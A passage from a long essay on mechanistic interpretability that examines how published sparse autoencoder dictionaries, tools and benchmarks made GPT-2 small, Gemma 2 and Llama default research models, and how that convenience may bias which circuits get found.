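The early advice was to start small. In his description of TransformerLens, Nanda writes that "you don't need large models or tons of compute" and that a small model in a Colab notebook is enough for many important open problems. He also had a scientific reason. In the December 2022 explainer, he predicts that his tiny models, with one to four layers, will contain circuits that generalise to far larger ones, and gives induction heads as an example. If that is right, researchers lose little by starting small. But induction heads are a favourable example, because researchers had already found them in models of many sizes.

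By 2024 the advice focused more on the choice of task. Rai and colleagues tell beginners to pick a task that the model performs with high accuracy, since otherwise there may be no definite mechanism to find. This is sound advice for any single study, but for someone who has already chosen GPT-2 small, it rules out most of what people now use language models for, including multi-step mathematics and writing working programs.

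By September 2025, advice to newcomers had shifted to Qwen3 as the default for research. It comes in many sizes, can answer with or without writing out its reasoning, and most of its models don't use the mixture-of-experts design, which makes models larger and harder to study. GPT-2 small remained the recommended model for practising the basic techniques.

Some researchers still defend GPT-2 small as a research subject. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which trains models on artificial languages to see what they can learn, compares it to the white mice of biology. GPT-2 small is open, small and easy to control during training, and the paper argues that its standard architecture means results "can be easily transferred to most LLMs". The first three traits are good reasons to study it, but the claim about transfer is a prediction that needs testing on other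 models, just as a vaccine that works in mice still needs trials in people.

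## How did published dictionaries and benchmarks make Gemma 2 and Llama defaults?

Google DeepMind set out to make Gemma 2 a default. On 31 July 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of SAE dictionaries for the Gemma 2 family. In the announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), its interpretability team said it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". Google introduced the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 the same day in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, so that model had published dictionaries from the start.

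Llama's best-known dictionaries came from outside Meta, from a group at Fudan University in Shanghai and the company Goodfire. All these releases saved other researchers work that few could have afforded, and gave them a reason to choose the same models.

### Why a dictionary works for only one model

An SAE, the small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions, has two halves. The encoder works out how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

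$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical report, trained each SAE to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0,$$

where the last term counts the active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a rougher copy of the activation.

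Everything in these formulas depends on the activations of one model. A residual stream activation is a list of 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so an SAE for one can't run on the other. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both use 4,096 numbers, so an SAE for Llama would run on Qwen, but its output would be meaningless. The two models started from different random weights, and nothing in their training makes the first number in Llama's list represent the same thing as the first in Qwen's.

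An SAE trained on one layer is also unreliable on other layers of the same model, because each layer changes what the residual stream contains. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's collection of SAEs for its Qwen models, describes each SAE as a set of features for "a specific layer of a specific model".

The main exception is a chat model made by further training a base model, because the base model's dictionary is useful for it too. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then replaced its activations with SAE reconstructions. SAEs from the base model damaged its predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself, although the base-model SAEs rebuilt the activations less accurately. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that chat training mostly changes how much the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that matter little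 for predicting the next token.

### What Gemma Scope cost

Gemma Scope covers three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. The models have 26 and 42 layers, and each site has SAEs of two sizes, which gives

$$(26 + 42) \times 3 \times 2 = 408$$

The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, including some extra sizes at selected layers and a few SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter model. Most come in several versions with different values of $\lambda$, which brings the total to over 2,000. Lieberum and colleagues trained each one on between 4 and 16 billion tokens.

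They saved the activations to disk first. For the residual stream at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens with 3,584 numbers each, at four bytes per number, take up

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes} \approx 104 \text{ tebibytes}.$$

A tebibyte is about 10% larger than a terabyte. At a cloud price of roughly 20 US dollars per terabyte per month, storing the activations for that one site costs about 2,300 dollars a month. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes), which would cost about 450,000 dollars a month at the same price.

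Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them by rerunning the model. They needed the same activations many times because they wanted to retrain SAEs with different settings. A researcher who wants one SAE and already knows the right settings can generate the activations during training and store almost nothing.

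The computing bill was over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. The announcement gives the cost as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The two figures agree. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and GPT-3 saw about 300 billion tokens, so the first estimate is

$$0.20 \times 6 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{22}$$

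operations. Gemma 2 9B saw 8 trillion tokens, which makes the second

$$0.15 \times 6 \times (9 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{22}.$$

Training a single SAE takes much less compute. When training an SAE with 131,000 features, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an older type of AI processor. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. Getting the activations also requires running Gemma 2 9B on the text, which takes roughly three times as many operations as training the SAE. But training SAEs of that size at all 126 sites in the model, with five values of $\lambda$ for each, would take the same eight chips about 21 months.

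A university lab can afford to train an SAE for one layer or a handful, but covering every layer of a model this size takes a company or an unusually well-equipped university group. Most researchers who want dictionaries for a whole model therefore have to use a model for which someone else has already trained them.

### What the other releases cover

Researchers had SAEs for GPT-2 small before Gemma Scope. Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, released a set covering every layer of the model's residual stream in February 2024, and OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, published others. SAEs also exist for the 70-million-parameter Pythia. The table compares the Bloom set with the main releases for larger models.

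| Release | Maker and date | Models | Layers | What the dictionaries describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small SAEs | Joseph Bloom, February 2024 | GPT-2 small | All | Residual stream |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All for 2B and 9B, three for 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs (27B: residual stream only); transcoders for 2B |
| Llama Scope | Fudan University, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders |
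| Goodfire SAEs | Goodfire, early 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One per model | Residual stream |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | All five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | All | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba, May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | Residual stream |

A transcoder predicts the output of only one MLP, which makes it the single-layer version of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Goodfire trained on GPT-2 small. It approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE represents what the model has already computed at a given point in the network.

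With an SAE for one layer, a researcher can look for features, use them to classify text, or steer the model by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream. Goodfire, for example, used its Llama SAEs in a commercial service for finding and controlling features. Its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, which Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page dates to February 2025, covers only layer 50 of 80. A researcher can use it to find a feature at that layer, such as one for legal language, but not to identify which earlier features produced it or what later layers do with it. Goodfire's SAE for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B covers only layer 19 of 32.

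Tracing a circuit through features requires dictionaries for many layers. Transcoders are particularly useful for this because, with attention patterns held fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is linear and easy to calculate. Qwen-Scope contains 544 SAEs across all layers and settings but no transcoders. Michael Hanna and colleagues had already released transcoders for Qwen3 in 2025, with 163,840 features per layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used them to study whether the models prepare for words they have not yet written.

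Storage and training demands limit coverage even at Google. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data for its second collection, about five times as much as for the first, and trained over a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Yet it released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. The paper explains that the number of parameters in such a transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, because features in each layer connect to all the later ones. Doubling the layers makes the transcoder about four times as large, even before allowing for the larger model's longer activation vectors.

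The makers also decide what a dictionary contains. Goodfire trained its SAEs on conversations with chatbots. Before release, it removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, either because they were harmful (mostly graphic descriptions of crimes) or because they never became active. A researcher who finds no feature for violent crime in the smaller model's dictionary therefore can't conclude that Llama lacks one. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs on mostly English text, and the SAEs did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings.

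### Neuronpedia and SAELens

A published SAE is a file of numbers. To learn what one of its features stands for, someone has to run the model on a lot of text, collect the passages that activate the feature and look for what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a free website founded by former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, has already done this for many published dictionaries. Each feature has a page with the passages that activate it most strongly, usually with a short explanation written by a language model. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions, or steer some of the models, without writing any code. Google DeepMind launched both of its Gemma collections with demos on the site.

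SAELens, a free software library, lets researchers load an SAE by name, as TransformerLens did for models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used it to load SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one short name for each model. But Gemma Scope's transcoders, which the paper's version of SAELens did not support, required choosing a file by hand for each layer. The paper's authors also wrote that they knew of no public transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, although *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used some that it credits to the 2024 Llama Scope release.

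The library's names also narrow the choice within a collection. Gemma Scope has several SAEs for each site, and Google DeepMind marked a "canonical" version for each site, with about 100 active features per token. The key-value paper used the canonical versions because people believe they are reasonably useful. Using the same SAEs makes results easier to compare, but anything peculiar to those SAEs will turn up in many papers.

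Demand for a model can also lead to new tools for it. In autumn 2025 Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand", in time for authors to answer their reviewers at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. It used Goodfire's SAE for layer 50, so authors could quickly get results for that layer of a large model.

### The models in the benchmarks

A benchmark for interpretability methods specifies which models to use, so researchers have to test a new method on those models to compare its scores with earlier ones. Three of the best-known benchmarks, all from 2025, include Gemma 2 2B.

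Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark to test methods for finding circuits and causal variables. They chose GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B because the models span a range of sizes, families and abilities, and because of their "prominence in MI" (mechanistic interpretability). The last reason is circular, since the benchmark will make the same models more prominent. They did include Qwen2.5, which few people had studied. They were more adventurous with tasks, and made two of the four new or nearly new to the field because they worried that researchers would otherwise keep refining methods on a narrow set of problems.

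GPT-2 small can't do the three tasks other than IOI, so it is of little use for studying them. It scored 6% on simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, 0% on addition and 3% on school science questions. Gemma 2 2B scored 100%, 74% and 79% (for science, on the easier set of questions). So researchers who wanted to study more demanding tasks had good reasons to switch from GPT-2 small, and Gemma 2 2B was a small, capable model that already had dictionaries.

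SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues, scores SAEs on several measures of how useful their features are. Its reference SAEs are for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Both models take little compute to run, which mattered because the SAEBench team trained more than 200 SAEs. Using Gemma 2 2B also allowed a comparison with Gemma Scope.

AxBench, from Stanford University, uses the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to test methods for detecting concepts in a model and for steering it. Its developers wanted to know whether SAEs outperform simpler methods, so they needed models that already had SAEs. Google DeepMind had trained SAEs on the chat version of the 9B model at only three layers, 9, 20 and 31, and AxBench used the last two.

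### Gemma 2 2B in October 2026

Google has since released Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, but researchers still test new methods on Gemma 2 2B. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced BeFOND, a new way to learn dictionaries. An ordinary SAE computes all the feature strengths in one step. BeFOND adjusts them over several steps, so that when one feature explains part of the activation, overlapping features become weaker. All its tests on a real language model used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

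In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know how the number of features affects an SAE. For Gemma Scope, they trained SAEs of six sizes, from about 16,000 features to 524,000, at one middle layer of each of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. In Gemma 2 2B, this was layer 12. Vafaii and colleagues used layer 12 because they compared SAEs over the same range of sizes, and it is the only layer of that model where Gemma Scope has the full range.

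BeFOND was compared with the Gemma Scope SAEs on two tests from SAEBench. The first measures how well a classifier can sort texts using only one feature, averaged over 113 tasks. The second measures whether changing a feature alters one fact (such as the country a city is in) without altering others. At the largest size tested, BeFOND scored 0.789 on the first test and 0.827 on the second after training on 50 million tokens. The Gemma Scope SAEs, trained on 8 billion tokens, scored 0.774 and 0.756. BeFOND matched Gemma Scope on the first test after only about 6 million tokens.

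This affects how much storage and computation it takes to study other models. Activations for 50 million tokens at one site of Gemma 2 2B take up 460 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. BeFOND's repeated steps require more computation per token, but ordinary SAEs can achieve some of the same reduction in training data. One recent type, also trained on 50 million tokens, matched Gemma Scope's score on the first test, and another came within a percentage point on the second. However, Vafaii and colleagues tested only one layer of one model, and shorter training probably loses some rare features. A feature that appears once in a million tokens would appear about 50 times in 50 million tokens and 8,000 times in 8 billion.

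At these prices, the reason to keep testing new methods on Gemma 2 2B is its published scores and SAEs more than the cost of training a dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues, for example, could have trained BeFOND just as easily on Olmo 3, but they would also have had to train good competitors, and readers would have had to trust that those were trained well.

### New defaults or more models?

By November 2026 Neuronpedia listed SAEs for many newer models. David Chanin had made SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Bartosz Cywinski for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and Andy Arditi for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The Olmo SAEs are especially useful because the Allen Institute also publishes the training data and checkpoints. Researchers can find a feature in a fairly capable model and look for the training text it came from, which they cannot do with Gemma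 or Llama.

Published dictionaries have let some research cover more models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* draws on eleven: four sizes of Gemma 3, Gemma 2 2B, two Llama models and four sizes of Qwen3. Two years earlier, that comparison would have required training most of the transcoders first. All eleven models still come from the three developers whose models have the most published dictionaries.

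Gemma 3 is replacing Gemma 2 as a default for teaching. ARENA, the course that had students reproduce the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, also had exercises with Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says ARENA will switch to the new collection, which covers Gemma 3. The Gemma Scope team has made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, so a third collection for Gemma 4 is less certain, and Gemma 3 could remain the default for some time.

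*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) shows both trends. It tests whether short explanations of SAE features still fit when the text is in another language or worded differently. The study deliberately uses standard models and SAEs in order to check the tools that people actually use. Its main model is Gemma 3 27B, and the overall pattern held when the central analyses were repeated on two smaller Gemma 3 models and on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. Gemma 3 had replaced Gemma 2 as the main model, but checking a second model family required no new dictionary.

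Such checks are most informative when the results agree. The Llama SAEs in that study differ from the Gemma ones in size and training method, so a pattern that appears in both is unlikely to depend on one particular model, SAE size or training method. If the results had differed, finding out whether the models or the SAEs were the cause would have required training matching SAEs for both models.

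The newer releases give researchers who need features at one layer more models to choose from. For tracing circuits across layers, they have mostly added newer Gemma and Qwen models to options that already included Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

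## How could choosing models for convenience distort what is found?

Published circuits could be a biased sample of the mechanisms in language models, even if all of them also exist in larger models. This bias is different from a false claim, such as misidentifying what an attention head does or presenting a peculiarity of GPT-2 small as a fact about language models in general. Finding a known circuit in a second model is evidence against such false claims, but it doesn't show which mechanisms researchers have missed.

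Choosing models for convenience could lead to either error in four ways. Weak models limit the behaviours researchers can study, and a model's design can shape its mechanisms. Researchers also develop their tools on particular models, and they mostly publish the circuits that gave clear results.

### Behaviours that weak models lack

Researchers can only study how a model does a task if the model can do it. In the part of MIB about finding causal variables, Mueller and colleagues discard every example that the model gets wrong. This is sensible, but it would leave almost no examples except those from IOI for GPT-2 small, which fails their other tasks.

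The usual methods also compare the scores of two possible next tokens, so they work best if the whole answer is one token. This can exclude models as well as tasks. When Mueller and colleagues looked for arithmetic circuits, they left out Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, which split numbers into digits. For 17 + 25, a model with a single token for "42" can give the whole answer at once, while a model that writes digit by digit has to account for the carry from 7 + 5 before it writes the 4. The two models may well add in different ways, and a search that requires one-token answers examines only the first.

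Orgad and colleagues point out that many mechanistic studies look at a single next-token prediction, while people use models to write long passages. Sharkey and colleagues call the choice of simple tasks "streetlight interpretability". They warn that this choice makes circuit discovery look easier than it is, noting that attempts to explain arbitrary behaviours have gone less well.

Studies that use short tasks can miss mechanisms such as planning. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing those features changed which word the line was likely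 to end on. Researchers can't find this mechanism in a model too weak to write rhyming couplets, or by using a task with a one-word answer.

To measure how much starting with easy tasks has distorted the findings, researchers could take one strong model and compare the mechanisms behind tasks that GPT-2 small can also do with those behind tasks it can't. If the harder tasks use the same kinds of heads and features in longer chains, the distortion is small. If they depend on kinds of components that easy tasks never use, the known mechanisms are a biased sample. Planning may involve such components, but one example doesn't show how many other kinds there are.

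### Marks left by a model's design

The developers of the standard models made different choices about the details of the transformer.

| Family | How the model represents position | Order within a layer | What it learned to predict | Which earlier tokens a head can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | A learned vector for each position | Attention, then MLP | The real next token | All |
| Pythia | Rotated queries and keys | Attention and MLP in parallel | The real next token | All |
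| Gemma 2 | Rotated queries and keys | Attention, then MLP | A larger model's probabilities (2B and 9B) | The last 4,096 in every other layer, all in the rest |
| Llama 3 | Rotated queries and keys | Attention, then MLP | The real next token | All |
| Qwen2.5 | Rotated queries and keys | Attention, then MLP | The real next token | All |

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 possible positions and adds it to the residual stream before the first layer. Any later component can therefore read from the stream that this is, say, the fifth token. The other families instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score that decides how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ is then

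$$q_i^\top R_{j-i}\,k_j,$$

where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Both designs allow a head that attends to the previous token. In GPT-2 that head can match the vector for position 5 with the vector for position 4, while in Llama it has to favour a distance of one. So a description of what the head does may hold in both models even if an explanation of how its weights do it holds in only one. An SAE trained on GPT-2 small may also contain features for absolute position that have no counterpart in Llama.

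Pythia differs from the rest in how it arranges a layer. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing $A$ for attention and $M$ for the MLP, a layer of GPT-2 computes

$$x' = x + A(x), \qquad x'' = x' + M(x'),$$

and a layer of Pythia computes

$$x'' = x + A(x) + M(x).$$

In Pythia, the MLP doesn't receive the output of attention in the same layer. If a task requires attention to retrieve a name and an MLP to process it, GPT-2 small can do both in one layer, but Pythia-160M needs two of its twelve. The same procedure could therefore produce circuits of different depths in two models of about the same size. GPT-2 also uses one table for turning tokens into numbers and back. Biderman and colleagues gave Pythia separate tables, because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

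Distillation changes what the two smaller Gemma 2 models learned from. Ordinary training penalises a model by $-\log p(t^*)$, where $t^*$ is the token that actually came next. Distillation uses

$$-\sum_t q(t)\,\log p(t),$$

where $q(t)$ is the larger model's probability for token $t$. After "John gave an apple to", the real text supplies only one continuation, such as "Mary". The larger model also indicates how plausible "his" and "the" would be. Gemma 2 2B might therefore have more detailed features for alternative continuations than a model of its size that learned from text alone, though this is only a hypothesis.

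Gemma 2 also limits its output scores, a technique called logit soft-capping. It replaces each raw score $z$ with

$$30\tanh(z/30),$$

so no score can exceed 30. This matters because researchers often measure a head's importance by how much it adds to a token's score. Suppose a head adds 5 to the raw score. If the score would otherwise be 0, the capped score rises by 4.95. If it would otherwise be 30, it rises by only 1.85. The head does the same thing both times but looks much less important the second time. Researchers can avoid this by measuring before the cap, so it distorts the measurement more than the mechanism. Gemma 2 caps its attention scores in the same way, at 50.

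Local attention probably matters little in the usual experiments. An IOI sentence has about 20 tokens, so a head with a 4,096-token window can attend to all of it. But only the 13 layers of Gemma 2 2B without such a window can have a head that fetches a fact directly from 5,000 tokens earlier. Researchers who test only short sentences will not see this difference between layers.

Llama 3.1 8B uses grouped-query attention (GQA), in which heads share keys and values in groups of four. This could affect how heads specialise. In IOI, a name mover head needs values that carry the name, while a duplicate token head has to pass on that the name occurred before. If the two were in the same group, their shared values would have to carry both kinds of information. Heads in the same group might therefore develop similar jobs, or individual heads might have more mixed ones. Sharing also affects experiments,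 because patching a value changes the input to all four heads.

Comparing GPT-2 small with Gemma 2 2B can't show which trait caused a difference, because the models differ in nearly all of these traits, as well as in size and data. To isolate one trait's effect, researchers could train two models that differ only in that trait and look for the same circuit in both. Google DeepMind trained such a pair to compare grouped-query attention with multi-head attention, but reported only benchmark scores.

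### Tools tuned on one model

If researchers improve a method until it works on GPT-2 small, it may be best at finding whatever GPT-2 small contains. Mueller and colleagues provide some evidence because they ran the same circuit-finding methods on several models. They score a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer over another, $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that behaves just like the whole model scores 1. Each method proposes circuits of many sizes, and its overall score is the average distance of $f$ from 1, so 0 is perfect. These are the results for IOI:

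| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too costly | Too costly |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Attribution patching is much faster than patching each connection because it estimates the effect instead of measuring it. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by computing it in several steps. All three methods look about equally good on GPT-2 small, so someone who tested only that model would have no reason to use the extra steps. On Qwen2.5, the extra steps make a big difference, and patching every connection does badly.

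Mueller and colleagues suggest that this last result may be due to their using fewer examples, because patching every connection is so slow. But the method also did badly on a model that they had trained to use a known circuit. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of the connections scores 1, it scored 0.28, against 0.71 for integrated gradients. Its near-perfect score on GPT-2 small was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Integrated gradients are more encouraging, since they worked well for IOI in all four models.

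Earlier findings can also determine which parts of a model researchers test. For the causal variables in IOI, Mueller and colleagues ran their baseline tests on the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. They left it to later researchers to find the relevant heads in the other three models.

A tool can miss mechanisms in any model. Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which takes the attention patterns as given. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so this method would leave that step unexplained. The team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because Claude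 doesn't always plan or because the CLT lacked features for some of the words.

Choosing models for convenience can distort findings through the tools developed on them. A tool that misses attention steps leaves out mechanisms, and one that ranks connections badly can include components that don't belong in a circuit. The best check is to run each tool on models not used to develop it, including some whose circuits are known in advance.

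### Clean circuits and messy ones

Sharkey and colleagues describe circuit analysis as a loop in which researchers guess what a component does, test the guess and revise it. Papers usually present only the final description, so readers can't tell how many tasks the researchers tried, or whether they started with Llama and switched to GPT-2 small because the circuit was tidier. If researchers publish only their tidier results, mechanisms will look tidier than they are, even if every paper is accurate. Lindsey and colleagues are unusual in reporting a success rate.

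Tidying can also make a description wrong. Haklay and colleagues rechecked a head in Pythia-160M that an earlier study of IOI had labelled a "previous-token" head. On 150 texts from the Pile, Pythia's training data, the head gave its highest attention score to the previous token only 42% of the time. It may do so more consistently on IOI sentences, in which case the label is accurate only for that task. They also found that several "value fetcher" heads in LLaMA-7B's entity-tracking circuit didn't consistently fit their published description.

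Average scores can also make a circuit seem like a better explanation than it is. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task but poorly describe what the model does on individual examples. To measure how much publication favours successful results, researchers could choose the tasks and models in advance and report every attempt, including the failures.

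### The streetlight effect in other sciences

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) presents an economic model of how known results can narrow a search. In the model, a group of people choose among projects over two periods, without knowing at first whether each project's value is low, medium or high. After the first period, everyone sees the value of every project that anyone tried. People who choose the same project each get its full value.

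In one of their numerical examples there are five people and five projects. A project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2, so an unknown one is worth 3.6 on average. Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project is worth 6. A person who chooses it twice gets 12. A person who tries an unknown project first, and then takes the better of that project and the known one, can expect

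$$3.6 + (0.2 \times 15 + 0.8 \times 6) = 11.4.$$

So everyone takes the known project, and nobody ever finds one worth 15. If all five had spread out over the four unknown projects, at least one of those would have been worth 15 with probability $1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$, and each person could have expected

$$3.6 + (0.59 \times 15 + 0.41 \times 6) \approx 14.9.$$

Each person's exploration would help the other four, but nobody takes that into account. The group would have done better knowing nothing, because then everyone would explore and expect about 14.6.

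The effect depends on how common high-value projects are. If they were more common, people would look for them without encouragement, and if they were much rarer, sticking with the known project would be best for the group as well.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment with 180 people, who played 20 rounds each in groups of five. Each round, players chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% likely), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). Showing them the location of a ruby at the start reduced the share of unknown mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points. It also made groups 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one, and reduced their earnings by about 5%. Showing them a topaz made no significant difference. Competition weakened the effect, which disappeared when only one player could profit from each mountain.

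The same paper looks for the effect in genetics. Tangier disease causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to one gene, which drew attention away from other candidates. They did not identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Researchers had only weak early leads on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon. They searched more widely and found its gene in 1991.

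Across thousands of diseases, breakthroughs were less likely and came later for those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 than for those with only weak leads. The gap is 16 percentage points and the delay 2.8 years in the paper's summary, but 11 points and 1.7 years in its main regression. There was still a delay among diseases for which researchers eventually found a high-value gene, so a lack of such genes can't be the whole explanation.

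Researchers were about 27% more likely to have explored a human gene before 2000 if it had a counterpart in laboratory mice, which makes it cheaper to study. Hoelzemann and colleagues used this difference to test for cause and effect. Diseases had fewer and later breakthroughs when more of the genes shared with mice happened to be moderately promising.

GPT-2 small resembles the revealed ruby in some ways. A researcher who studies it can expect a usable result, and anyone who works out a circuit or trains a dictionary for a new model has to do the work but shares the benefit with everyone else. The theory also shows how a field can end up with a biased sample even if all its claims are true.

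The comparison fails in an important respect, though, because players in the economic model learn nothing about the other mountains from the value of one. Researchers study GPT-2 small partly because they hope its mechanisms recur in larger models, and if they do, studying GPT-2 small is also a way of exploring Llama. The players also learn at once what they have found, while nobody can yet say which circuits will turn out to be the most valuable. And all the mountains take the same resources to explore, whereas GPT-2 small takes far fewer to study than Llama, so some of the concentration would exist even if nobody had published anything about GPT-2 small. Competition may matter too, because a tenth paper on IOI in GPT-2 small is less novel than the first, which gives researchers a reason to move on.

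### The precedent of BERT

Before GPT-2 small became a default, much of the research on language models used Google's BERT. Most of the thousands of papers on it relied on the copies that Google had released. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 new copies of the 110-million-parameter version with different random seeds, to find out which conclusions were about BERT's design and training and which were about one particular copy. Each copy took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

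Their main example was gender bias. They built a system on top of each copy to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation between the system's gender associations for each occupation and the real proportions of men and women in it, so 0 means no such bias. Accuracy stayed around 62.6% across copies, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Someone with only one copy could have concluded that BERT was almost unbiased or strongly biased, depending on the copy.

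Sellam and colleagues then trained each copy of BERT a little further on text in which they had randomly swapped masculine and feminine pronouns. The average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and most copies improved. Here a conclusion about the effect of the extra training was more reliable than a conclusion about how biased BERT is, partly because they compared each copy with itself. Scores after the extra training ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, overlapping the original range, so comparing one treated copy with a different untreated one could have made the treatment look harmful.

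They also trained 25 copies on the altered text from the start. The average fell further, from 0.26 to 0.19, but this might have been chance. When they repeatedly drew random samples of both the copies and the occupations, the improvement vanished in 13% of the samples. It vanished in only 0.5% when they varied the copies but kept the occupations fixed, which would have made the improvement look well established. For a circuit, the equivalent mistake would be to test many seeds of a model on the same few sentence templates.

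Sellam and colleagues measured only what their models did. Two copies with the same bias score could still have produced it with different heads.

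## Which findings changed when other models were examined?

Several findings from GPT-2 and Pythia look different in Llama or Qwen. The models differ in which components they use to recall facts, in whether a few attention heads determine if the model outputs a known fact or a false statement from the prompt, and in how many heads a task depends on. But some of these differences depend heavily on how researchers measured them. Grouped-query attention (GQA), one proposed explanation for the differences, doesn't fit the evidence well.

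### Recalling facts

A model that continues "Wallmerod, a town in" with "Germany" must store that fact in its weights. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues traced such facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They concluded that MLPs retrieve the fact when the model processes the last token of the subject, here the end of "Wallmerod". Choe, Cho and colleagues extended the experiment to 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). For each model, they used 100 sentences that it completed correctly and tested the attention and MLP parts of each layer in three ways.

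The first test is restoration. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, so the model can no longer tell which town the sentence is about. They then restore the output of one attention or MLP part to its value from the undisturbed run and measure how much of the right answer comes back:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Germany} \mid \text{noise, one output restored}) - P(\text{Germany} \mid \text{noise}).$$

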